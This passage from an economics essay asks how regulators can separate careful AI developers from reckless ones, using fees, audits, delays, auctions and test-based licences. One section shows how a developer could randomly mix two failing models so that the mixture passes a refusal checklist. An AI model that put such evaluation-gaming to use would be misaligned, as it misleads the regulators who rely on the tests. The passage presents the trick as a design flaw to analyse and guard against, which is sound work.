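The single employer discussed earlier needed no credentials because it could sort applicants by wage. In an online appendix, Yang changes the model so that employers compete, and wasteful credentials reappear. A simplified example with two lengths of working week shows why:

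| | Able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a normal week | 10 | 5 |
| Output in a long week | 14 | 7 |
| Cost to the worker of a normal week | 1 | 2 |
| Cost to the worker of a long week | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of passing a useless exam | 0.5 | 6 |

A single employer has to worry that able workers will pose as less able, and an exam that able workers find easy does nothing to stop this.

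When employers compete, they bid up each worker's wage until it equals the worker's output. An able worker can then earn 10 for a normal week and has no reason to pose as less able, but a less able worker would like to pose as able and earn 10 instead of 5. The binding constraint is now the upward one, which keeps less able workers from posing as able. A burden can relax this constraint when able workers find the burden easier to bear.

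Employers could separate the workers without an exam by paying 14 for a long week. A less able worker would gain only 2 from that job, compared with 3 from a normal week at a wage of 5. An able worker would gain 8 from the long week, but would gain 9 from a normal week at a wage of 10. An employer that offers 10 for a normal week to anyone who passes the exam can attract the able workers, since they would still gain 8.5 after taking it. A less able worker who took the exam would gain only 2, less than the 3 from a normal week at a wage of 5.

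Yang proves a general version for two types of worker. A set of offers must include some of the wasteful activity if it separates the types, employers break even on it, and no other such set would make one type better off without hurting the other. The proof assumes that a small amount of this activity hurts able workers very little and less able ones a lot, so positive correlation alone is not enough. If the exam in the example lowered able workers' payoff by more than 1, they would prefer the long week.

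An AI developer that sells to safety-minded customers is in a similar position to the able worker. It could prove that it is careful by restricting its model more than its customers need, which is like working a long week. A voluntary audit might prove the same thing more cheaply. Such audits could therefore survive in the market even if a regulator that can charge fees has no use for them.

### Developers with somewhere else to go

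In the earlier example, the licence that demands safety work is worth 8 to the careful developer and 4 to the reckless one after they pay for that work. An audit costs the careful developer 1 and the reckless one 3. The careful developer's model does 2 of good, while the reckless one's does 5 of harm. When neither could go elsewhere, a fee of 8 kept the reckless developer out without an audit.

Now suppose that the careful developer could earn 6 in another country, where officials know its record and would not admit the reckless developer. It will stay only if the fee and the audit together cost it no more than 2:

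| Offer | Careful developer's payoff | Reckless developer's payoff | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for 2, no audit | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Licence for 2, or a payment of 2 for releasing nothing anywhere | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Licence for 1 with the audit | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |

The audit is now useful even though the careful developer finds it easier. The regulator should attach it to the licence meant for the careful developer, because it deters the reckless developer from choosing that licence. The foreign offer works much like a legal cap on fees, except that the regulator must also lower its fee by the audit's cost to the careful developer.

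The regulator therefore has to compare how much each developer gains from the licence over its best alternative. Here the careful developer gains 2 and the reckless one gains 4, so the reckless developer is effectively the high type. If both could earn 6 abroad, perhaps in a country that requires no safety work, the reckless developer would leave voluntarily and the audit would again be useless. But the reckless developer's model might still reach the first country's citizens over the internet.

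Regulators may also compete with each other. Suppose two countries both want the careful developer, and neither can tell it from the reckless one. They undercut each other until an unaudited licence costs 1.5, the fee at which a country that licenses both developers breaks even. One country can then cut its fee to 0.9 and require three-tenths of the audit. This costs the careful developer 1.2 in total, so it moves there. It would cost the reckless developer 1.8, so that developer stays, and its host now loses 3.5. If the host closes its scheme, the reckless developer will apply to the other country, which will have to lengthen its audit to keep that developer out.

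Competition in this example lowers fees and makes audits more burdensome, whereas people usually fear that competing regulators will relax their rules. But the example assumes that a model harms only the country that licenses it. If the harm crosses borders, a country gains less by turning a reckless developer away, and it may prefer to attract the business with lax rules and let other countries share the damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid such a race to the bottom.

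Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit the regulator. Their makers may be out of its reach, and customers who find a licence holder's product too expensive or restricted can use them instead. Suppose this competition cuts the value of permission from 10 to 5. The careful developer has 3 left after its safety work, while the reckless one would make a loss and doesn't apply. If the value falls to 2.5, the careful developer has only 0.5 left, so an audit that costs it 1 will stop it from applying too. Customers would then be left with the models that the rule doesn't cover.

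The regulator could still impose safety standards on local companies that adapt open-weight models for particular uses. But in the model by Laufer and colleagues, weak standards can backfire because the original developer may invest very little in safety and rely on those companies to meet the minimum.

### Voluntary hardship as a signal

AI companies have already accepted various burdens that no law required. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals into four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can take on sunk costs, which it pays up front, for example for testing facilities, or instalment costs, which it has to keep paying, for example for continuous verification. It can also take on reducible costs, which it pays up front but can recover over time, as it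 might with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

In one of the report's case studies, Anthropic held back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats the delay as an instalment cost and as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush to market. By Spence's test, the delay separated Anthropic from reckless developers only if a reckless company would have lost more by waiting than it could have gained from a reputation for safety. Nobody has measured either amount. An outsider would also have had trouble telling a deliberate delay from one caused by an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power.

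Anthropic made a more visible sacrifice in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that the company judged the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for broad release and gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare. The system card made it harder to argue that Anthropic had nothing to release. But a reckless company might also have held the model back if it feared lawsuits or could earn enough from the partners.

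Making a promise is easier for a developer than accepting a delay. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

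The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Since companies with such different records had all made the same promises, signing *pooled* careful companies with careless ones and revealed little about which were which. The commitments had no monitoring system and no penalty for breaking them, so a company that didn't intend to keep them had little reason not to sign.

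The scores are more informative than the signatures, but they measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices secret. The scores also distinguish frontier developers from other companies better than they distinguish frontier developers from each other. The top six companies, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

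The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave companies another chance to sign or refuse. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act applies to all of them anyway, and the code offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply, so even a reckless developer had a reason to sign. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its refusal distinguished it from the other companies, but a company could raise those objections whether or not its models were safe.

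### The promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause looked like a more serious signal. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) says that it hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Eleven other companies now have one (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). This imitation may have made the industry safer, but it also means having a framework no longer distinguishes a careful developer.

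In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise had been a weak signal even before that. Anthropic would give up nothing until a model became dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so a reckless company could have made the same promise and broken it later. A footnote in later versions of the policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They thought an actual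 pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, but they already doubted that one would ever happen.

Some of the policy's other requirements did cost money and effort. Anthropic built new filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the company describes the cost as reasonable, and some competitors have introduced similar filters, so this too is weak evidence that Anthropic is a different type of developer from them.

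Dropping the promise doesn't show that Anthropic is reckless either. If a pause would make a careful developer lose its place in the market, that loss may exceed anything it could gain from a better reputation, and careful and reckless developers alike will refuse to commit. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes this dilemma, in which companies can send signals that require little sacrifice without changing their behaviour, while those that require a large one may be incompatible with commercial success.

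A company's type may also change after it has sent a signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for governments that want to reassure rivals about powerful AI. A government that is sincere today may have different leaders or aims once it has more power. The stakes may also grow until the consequences of breaking a promise look trivial by comparison. Both problems apply to AI companies, whose managers can change and whose next model may be worth far more than the last.

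Some of the promises in Anthropic's new policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have adopted strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match those measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

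A law that required every developer to pause under the same conditions would solve this problem, and each developer would lose less by pausing. But developers would then pause because they had to, so a pause would no longer help anyone tell careful companies from reckless ones.

### When developers compete for approval

Yang's model also leaves out how developers affect each other. Suppose the careful developer would lose 3 in sales if the regulator licensed the reckless one too. The careful developer would then gain from any hurdle that kept its rival out and cost it less than 3, even a completely wasteful one. A reckless company would have the same reason to support a hurdle that was harder for its rivals to clear. A developer's enthusiasm for burdensome rules is therefore poor evidence that it is careful.

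A regulator might make better use of this rivalry. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. A developer bids by spending money to make its model more compliant, and it can't recover that money.

The regulator first sets a minimum level of compliance and rejects any model that falls short. It then pairs the remaining models at random and compares their compliance. Both developers in a pair may deploy, but the one with the more compliant model also receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval for a product. Each developer knows how much it values deployment and the premium, but not how much its rivals value them.

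A simple version shows why developers would exceed the minimum. Suppose two developers have met it, and each values the premium at some amount between 0 and 6, with every amount equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at *v* spends another *v*²/12. If its rival follows this rule, a developer that spends *w*²/12 wins with probability *w*/6, so its expected gain is

v · w/6 − w²/12

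This is largest when *w* equals *v*, so neither developer wants to depart from the rule. A developer that values the premium at 6 spends 3 extra, and one that values it at 3 spends 0.75 extra. The average extra spending is 1. With only a minimum standard, both would spend nothing extra.

Bornstein and colleagues show that their fuller model has equilibria in which developers exceed the minimum. In their experiments, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. More developers take part because the premium can make applying worthwhile for a company that values deployment at slightly less than the cost of meeting the minimum.

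This spending makes the models more compliant, so it isn't a burden in Yang's sense. But the auction doesn't separate careful developers from reckless ones. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a given amount of money buys the same compliance for every developer, so the developer that values the prize more spends more and wins. In reality, a careful developer with low safety costs might win while spending less, but only if the regulator could measure safety accurately. Bornstein and colleagues also reduce compliance to a single score and assume that developers and the regulator test models on data from the same source.

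The small number of frontier developers would also cause problems. With five, one would have no opponent, and the other four might learn to do only the minimum and let chance decide who gets the premium. The regulator would also have to choose the score carefully. If the score rewarded the volume of safety paperwork, developers would compete to produce more of it, and the auction would waste more than a fixed paperwork requirement would.

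## Delayed release is a different kind of burden

Yang's theorem assumes that the cost of a burden is separate from the value of permission, but a delay doesn't fit this assumption. Losing six months of sales costs a company little if few people want its model, and a great deal if millions of customers are waiting for it.

### Tolls and damages

*Screening with Tolls and Damages* (Tokarski, 2026) divides hurdles into two groups. A *toll* is a burden separate from the value of what people receive, such as fees, queues and paperwork. A *damage* lowers that value, through delays, poor quality or restrictions on use.

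Tokarski compares two ways of giving out clinic appointments. People who queue before the clinic opens lose a few hours, whatever is wrong with them. People on a waiting list lose weeks of treatment, which is worse for someone with an untreated injury than for someone who wants a routine check-up.

In the model, a person who values a good at *a* gets

x · a − c

where *c* is the toll and *x* is the share of the value that remains after any damage. A delay that destroys a share *d* of the value leaves x = 1 − d. Real delays also include a toll, since a developer has to keep paying its staff while a finished model sits idle, but the examples below count only the damage.

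In Tokarski's first result, a designer has a limited supply of one good, and everyone who goes without it gets an alternative that they all value equally. Any scheme that uses damages is then *weakly Pareto-dominated* by one that uses only tolls, meaning that the tolls-only scheme leaves everyone at least as well off.

For example, suppose three people want a good, but there are only two units of it. The alternative is worth 1 to each of them. The designer can put off the person who values the good least with a toll of 1 or by destroying half of the good's value:

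| Value of the undamaged good | What is left after a toll of 1 | What is left after losing half the value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |

Either way, the first person is indifferent and can take the alternative. But the other two people, who the designer wants to have the good, lose more from the damage than from the toll. This is true even if the toll is entirely wasted, like time in a queue. If the toll is a fee, the designer also collects 2.

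Sitting in a traffic jam is similarly a damage, because it does the most harm to drivers who most need to arrive early. A road charge that keeps the same number of cars away costs these drivers no more than it costs others.

Tokarski adds that, by the same reasoning, the better of two wasteful hurdles is the one whose burden rises less steeply with the value of the good. An evaluation that ties up computers a developer needs to serve its customers may burden a developer more if it has more customers, so it shares some of the drawbacks of a delay.

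However, Tokarski's designer wants the good to go to the people who value it most. An AI regulator may want to exclude the developer that values release most, because its model would do the most harm. A damage that takes the same share of the good's value from everyone drives out the applicants who value it least first, as does a toll that is the same for everyone.

### When damages can help

Damages can be useful when there are two scarce kinds of good and people who value one highly also tend to value the other highly. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to supervise one public release and one release limited to vetted customers. Two developers each want one of these permissions:

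| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of limited release | 2 | 6 |
| Value of public release | 6 | 10 |
| Payoff with a toll of 4 on public release | 2 | 6 |
| Payoff if a delay destroys 40% of public release's value | 3.6 | 6 |

Both developers gain 4 by moving from limited to public release, so both will choose public release unless the toll on it is at least 4. A delay works better here. If it cuts the value of public release by 40%, the larger developer is willing to take limited release, while the smaller one still prefers public release and keeps 3.6. The developers' total payoff is then 9.6, up from 8 under a toll of 4.

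This works because tolls sort developers by the difference between their two values, while damages sort them by the ratio. But the delay is better than the toll only if the toll is wasted. If the toll is a fee and a dollar is worth as much to the regulator as to the developers, the total with the toll is 12.

Tokarski finds that tolls alone are more likely to be best when people who value one good highly tend to place a low value on the other. People who need an appointment at a local office usually prefer the nearest one, so busy offices should charge more instead of letting waiting lists grow. In public housing, the neediest households may value every flat highly, so different waiting times for different flats may help.

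An AI regulator can usually grant as many permissions of each kind as it likes, so the exception matters only if the regulator is short of something it needs to supervise releases, such as staff.

### When a delay takes the same share from everyone

In the earlier example, two developers value deployment at 2 and 3, and the reckless one has the higher value. If a delay destroys a share *d* of each developer's value, they keep 2(1 − d) and 3(1 − d). Both amounts are positive unless the delay destroys all the value, so both developers still apply. The delay therefore achieves nothing beyond what the regulator might learn in the meantime.

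The delay may even exclude the careful developer and not the reckless one. Suppose each could earn 1 by keeping an older model on sale instead of applying. A delay that destroys slightly more than half of the value would leave the careful developer with less than 1, so it would not apply, while the reckless one would still have almost 1.5 and would apply.

Adding a fee lets the regulator sort the developers, but only by eagerness. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and reckless developers, and the delay destroys half the value. The regulator could charge 1 for delayed release and 2.5 for immediate release. The careful developer breaks even by waiting. The reckless one gets 0.5 either way, so it is willing to pay for immediate release.

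The average fee is then 1.75, halfway between the 2 that the regulator could collect by charging everyone 2 with no delay and the average of 1.5 from charging 3 and selling only to the reckless developer. A longer delay brings revenue closer to 1.5 and a shorter one brings it closer to 2, so no length of delay raises more than charging everyone 2.

The menu is also bad for safety, because the careful developer waits while the reckless one releases its model immediately. Delayed release is a limited form of permission, like a licence that covers only half of a model's uses. The two are equivalent if the delay reduces harm and value in the same proportion. In the earlier example where the reckless developer caused harm of 5, no combination of fees and partial deployment could make licensing worthwhile, so no combination of fees and delays of this kind could either.

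In the 2022 version of his paper, Yang proved a more general result for a seller whose costs don't depend on who buys. Delay can't raise profit if buyers who value the product more tend to be more patient, meaning that they lose a smaller share of that value by waiting. The result also covers equally patient buyers, a case Nancy Stokey analysed in 1979.

Offering a delayed option can raise a seller's revenue if the buyers who value the product more are less patient. In Yang's example, half of buyers lose nothing by waiting, and their values for the product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other half lose half of the value by waiting, and their values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The best single price is 1, which brings in an average of 0.5 per potential buyer. If the seller also offers later delivery for 0.5, the average rises to 0.625.

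In *Allocating Positional Goods*, Xiao (2026) finds a similar use for delay in the sale of priority service. The seller can serve low-value buyers after an excessive wait instead of turning them away. In one example, the wait removes the part of the service's value that differs between buyers, and the seller charges for the rest.

A regulator could copy this if part of the value of release didn't depend on speed. Suppose delayed release is worth 1 to every developer, while immediate release is worth 2 to the careful developer and 3 to the reckless one. The regulator can charge 1 for delayed release and 3 for immediate release. If 60% of developers are reckless, this brings in an average of 2.2 per developer, compared with 2 from the best plain fee, but the reckless developers still release first.

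Delay can't raise revenue in Xiao's model if the buyers who mind waiting most also gain least from buying. This may be the case for a licence that demands safety work, because the reckless developer gains less from it and may also be in a greater hurry.

### When a lead disappears during the wait

Now suppose the reckless developer values release at 3 only because it expects to be first, and that this advantage disappears within six months. The careful developer has loyal customers who will mostly still be there:

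| | Careful developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of immediate release | 2 | 3 |
| Loss from waiting six months | 0.5 | 3 |
| Value of release after six months | 1.5 | 0 |

If the regulator makes everyone wait six months and charges a fee of 1.5, only the careful developer applies. When the reckless developer's model would cause harm of 5, this gives the regulator an average payoff of 0.75. With fees alone, it could get only 0.

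A fee also lets the regulator shorten the wait. Suppose both developers' losses build up evenly over the six months. After 2.4 months, release is worth 1.8 to each developer. If the wait is slightly longer, only the careful developer will pay a fee of almost 1.8, and charging it raises the regulator's average payoff to almost 0.9. As with the earlier audits, the wait only has to offset the extra 1 that immediate release is worth to the reckless developer.

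However, the example assumes that rivals can catch up while the reckless developer waits. If the rivals also have to wait six months, the developer that finishes first will still release first. Similarly, in Xiao's model, one buyer can move up the order only if another moves down. A uniform wait would remove the lead if developers outside the regulator's reach caught up, or if the regulator approved all the waiting models on the same day.

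The reckless developer may also keep its lead during the wait by using the model internally to build a better successor. If it kept more than half of its original 3, delayed release would be worth more to it than to the careful developer, and no fee could exclude it without also excluding the careful developer.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with voluntarily waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models. A law that delayed only public release would not require a reckless developer to make even this short wait.

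The length of the delay could also depend on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of more capable models until their safeguards have improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting computing power because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

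Suppose each month of delay destroys a tenth of the release's original value for both developers. If the careful developer has adequate safeguards after one month and the reckless one needs six, release is worth 1.8 to the careful developer and 1.2 to the reckless one. A fee between these amounts would separate them even though they are equally patient. But the regulator would have to be able to judge the safeguards, and the delay would then help enforce a safety requirement, so it would not be a pure burden.

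### What recent delays suggest

Frontier developers have recently delayed several models, but news reports give no figures for what the delays cost. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

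OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On the day news of the delay came out, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model for office work and software development. Anthropic kept its prices the same but said the new model was at least 30% faster than the previous one and could cut the cost of a task by up to 30%. OpenAI had planned to use its delayed model in Codex, its coding tool, so the two models would have competed for some of the same customers.

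Less than a week earlier, according to another Yicai headline, both companies had launched new models and cut prices by up to 50% on the same day. This suggests that a developer delayed by a few weeks can lose sales or have to charge less. It doesn't show that a reckless developer would lose a larger share than a careful one.

It is also hard to estimate how much Anthropic loses from its own delays. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the decision doesn't affect the models already on sale. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects, so it put some of the resources meant for training to other use. A company that has to hold back a finished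 model may lose more.

Anthropic has also delayed releases. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", including a pause in releasing new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But neither company lost its whole business by waiting, because customers could keep using its existing models.

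The pace of releases gives a rough idea of how much a delay might cost. If a new model earns most of its money in the six months before a better one replaces it, and the delay doesn't postpone the replacement, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of that time, whether the developer is careful or reckless. At least for established companies, the evidence therefore fits the view that both kinds of developer lose a similar proportion of their earnings better than the view that a short wait makes a lead worthless.

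This evidence is weak, though, because both companies chose to wait. A developer that expected to lose everything by waiting would probably not have volunteered. The companies may also have saved money by avoiding the consequences of releasing an unsafe model, so their delays may have cost them less than the sales they lost.

A new company with no other product could lose far more from a delay, whether it is careful or reckless. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after a stock market debut that followed an $81 billion share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A startup with a few months of cash left could not wait as easily.

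Suppose the careful developer is such a startup, and a delay cuts the value of its release from 2 to 0.5, while an established but reckless rival's falls only from 3 to 2.5. The regulator would have to charge at least 2.5 to keep the rival out, but the startup would drop out once the fee reached 0.5.

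## Audits and evaluations that reveal something

The audits in most of these examples revealed nothing, so a regulator could use them only as a burden. A real audit or evaluation produces a result, which may depend on how safe the developer is. In that case, a reckless developer has a reason to stay away because it expects to fail, even if the process is no harder for it than for a careful developer.

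### A test that the reckless developer expects to fail

Take the example in which permission to deploy is worth 2 to the careful developer and 3 to the reckless one, whose model would do 5 of harm. The two are equally common. No set of fees could attract the careful developer and keep the reckless one out, so the regulator did best to license nobody. Now suppose the regulator has a safety test that the careful developer's model passes 90% of the time and the reckless developer's model passes 30% of the time. It charges 1.8 for permission, plus a penalty of 2 if the model fails:

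| | Careful developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of permission | 2 | 3 |
| Fee | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance of failing | 10% | 70% |
| Average penalty | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Average payoff from applying | 0 | −0.2 |

With a slightly lower fee, the careful developer would gain by applying and the reckless one would still lose. The regulator's average payoff would be almost the whole surplus of 1, compared with only 0.5 from paying the reckless developer to stay out.

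Yang's theorem doesn't cover this test. In his model, everyone who chooses the same option pays the same fee, but here the careful developer pays 2 on average and the reckless one would pay 3.2. The test can therefore help even where the theorem shows that burdens are useless. Suppose the reckless developer's model did only 2.5 of harm, so that the surplus condition held, and suppose the reckless developer found burdens easier. Without a test, the regulator's best option would be a plain fee of 2, for an average of 0.75. With the test, it could offer the same tested permission as before and also sell untested permission for 3. The careful developer would take the test, the reckless one would pay 3, and the average would rise to 1.25.

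If taking the test costs each developer 0.3, the regulator has to cut the fee to 1.5. When the reckless developer's model would cause harm of 5, this lowers the regulator's average from 1 to 0.85, which is still far better than licensing nobody. If half of the testing cost comes from paperwork that never affects the result, only that half is a burden in Yang's sense, and dropping it would raise the average to 0.925.

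The test has to be reasonably accurate. Permission is worth 1 more to the reckless developer than to the careful one, so the penalty must be at least 1 divided by the difference in their pass rates, or 1.67 here. If the reckless developer passed 85% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 20. That is ten times what permission is worth to the careful developer, which might go bankrupt if it failed by bad luck.

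The regulator could refuse permission to any developer that fails and keep its application fee, instead of charging a penalty. Before the fee, applying is worth 1.8 to the careful developer (90% of 2) and 0.9 to the reckless one (30% of 3), so any fee between these amounts separates them. The regulator gets at most 0.9 on average, slightly less than before, because a tenth of careful developers fail and can't deploy.

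The regulator would have to charge the fee for every attempt. If one fee covered three independent attempts, the reckless developer would pass at least once 66% of the time. Applying would then be worth 1.97 to the reckless developer and just under 2 to the careful one, so only a fee in that narrow range would deter the first without deterring the second.

### When two failing models can pass together

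Most regulators would want to check more than one thing. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can use test results to admit every compliant AI provider and no others. In their model, the regulator sees how a system responds to test cases but not how it works inside. They define a provider's type as its *evidence distribution*, which is how often it produces each possible result.

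In the model, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the price of the provider's service, and the cap depends on the provider's test results. The regulator succeeds if no licence lets a non-compliant provider recover the entry fee on average, while every compliant provider can profit from at least one.

Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can write such a menu if and only if the evidence distributions of non-compliant providers form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a *credal set*. Convexity means that any mixture of non-compliant distributions must also be non-compliant. A closed set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the pass mark must count as non-compliant.

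The condition is necessary because, whatever menu the regulator writes, the providers it keeps out form a closed convex set. If a provider uses one model for half of its requests and another for the rest, its average earnings under any licence are halfway between what the two models would earn separately. So if neither model could recover the fee, the mixture can't either, which makes the set convex. The set is closed because a provider whose results are the limit of results that never recover the fee can't recover it either.

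Singh and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient by using a standard theorem about separating a point from a closed, convex set. By this theorem, for any compliant provider, some way of scoring test results gives it a higher average than every non-compliant provider. The regulator scales this score so that the best non-compliant provider just breaks even, and the compliant one then makes a profit.

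A checklist can easily violate the condition. Suppose a developer must refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 75% of dangerous requests about hacking:

| | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | Fails |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 77.5% | 77.5% | Passes |

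The developer has improved neither model, but the combination passes. The regulator can't fix this by adjusting its fees. Any licence that was profitable for the mixture would also be profitable for A or B alone, since the average of two amounts can't exceed both. If the regulator withdrew every such licence, it would also shut out an honest developer whose single model refused 77.5% of each kind of request.

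No item on the checklist causes a problem by itself. The set of models that fail the biology item is convex, and so is the set that fail the hacking item. But a developer is non-compliant if its model fails either item, and the union of two convex sets usually isn't convex.

Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is for the regulator to treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. In the example, a model that refuses every biology request and exactly 75% of hacking requests just fails, and so does one with these rates reversed. An equal mixture of the two refuses 87.5% of each kind of request. To exclude all such mixtures, the regulator would have to require the two rates to total more than 175%, which would also fail an honest model that scored 85% on both.

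Alternatively, the regulator could require the average of the two rates to exceed 80%. This would exclude A, B and any mixture of them, and admit the honest model with 85% on both. But it would also admit a model that refused every biology request and only 65% of hacking requests.

A developer could object that the mixture of A and B refuses 77.5% of each kind of request, so it deserves to pass. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the standard. An attacker refused by one model can resend the request and may reach the other, so the average may understate the danger. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could test A and B separately, which is a reason to pay for this more intrusive kind of audit. The theorem doesn't cover such audits because its regulator works only from outside.

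### Making developers bet on their results

Singh and colleagues also show how to build a licence from a series of tests. The developer in effect bets its entry fee on its own results. Suppose the regulator wants to exclude developers that pass no more than 60% of the time. Each pass multiplies the amount the developer may earn by 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. At a pass rate of 60%, the developer breaks even on average. After five independent tests, a developer with a pass rate of 90% may earn an average of 3.7 times its entry fee, while one with a pass rate of 30% may earn only 0.17 times.

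Safe and unsafe models have to perform differently on the tests. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The non-compliant model often relied on the background, while the compliant one was trained to rely on it less. With an entry fee of 15, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, and the non-compliant model never recovered its fee.

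Almost all of the difference between the two models came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. They scored about the same on easy cases. A regulator that demanded thousands of extra easy cases would use up computing power and learn very little, so most of that testing would be a burden. The regulator could learn much more from a few hard cases.

These licences require a regulator that can limit what companies earn. They also depend on developers' expectations. Singh and colleagues assume that a developer knows its own evidence distribution and doesn't apply if it expects to lose money, but a developer that is wrong about its model may apply anyway.

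### Developers that misjudge their own models

Guerreiro and colleagues study this problem in a two-period model. A developer can release its product to everyone immediately or first try it on a limited group of users. The trial may reveal how much harm the product does, and the developer or regulator can then decide whether to release it more widely.

Suppose a model is worth 3 to its developer in each of two periods. The regulator thinks there is an even chance that full release would cause harm of 10 per period, and otherwise none, so it expects full release to lose 2 in the first period. A trial with a tenth of the users would lose only 0.2 on average and would reveal whether the model is harmful. The regulator could then release the model in the second period if it proved harmless, which is worth 1.5 on average, for a total of 1.3. Releasing the model to everyone immediately would also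 reveal whether it is harmful, but the total would be −0.5, because the expected loss in the first period would be 2 instead of 0.2.

Now suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10%. Even if it must pay for all the harm it causes, it expects to gain 4.7 from releasing immediately and only 2.9 from starting with a trial, so it skips the trial. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, liability works when developers and society share beliefs about the risk, but it can't deter a developer that doesn't expect to cause any damage.

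The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm that the regulator itself expects. In the simple example, this would persuade the developer to run the trial. But in the full model, a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, so the regulator also has to get the developer to choose the right size. An optimistic developer thinks good news is likely, so it values the information more and runs too large a trial. A higher tax on optimists would correct this, but the regulator can't see what developers believe, so they would all claim to be pessimists.

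A single tax rate has to suit the average developer, so some still run trials of the wrong size. Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits work better. The regulator caps the number of users in the trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the product withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, wants at least as large a trial as the regulator does, and so uses its full allowance. The cap couldn't stop a developer more pessimistic than the regulator from running a smaller trial.

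This result applies only to taxes charged at a fixed rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong trial size would work as well as the cap, as would a large enough subsidy for choosing the right size. But both require the regulator to work out the right size first, so neither reduces what it needs to know.

They also stress that the trial is meant to produce information that neither the developer nor the regulator had, not to sort developers by type. Its value comes from what it reveals and the decision that follows. If the regulator already knew enough to decide, or would make the same decision whatever the trial found, the trial would only impose the private cost of delay.

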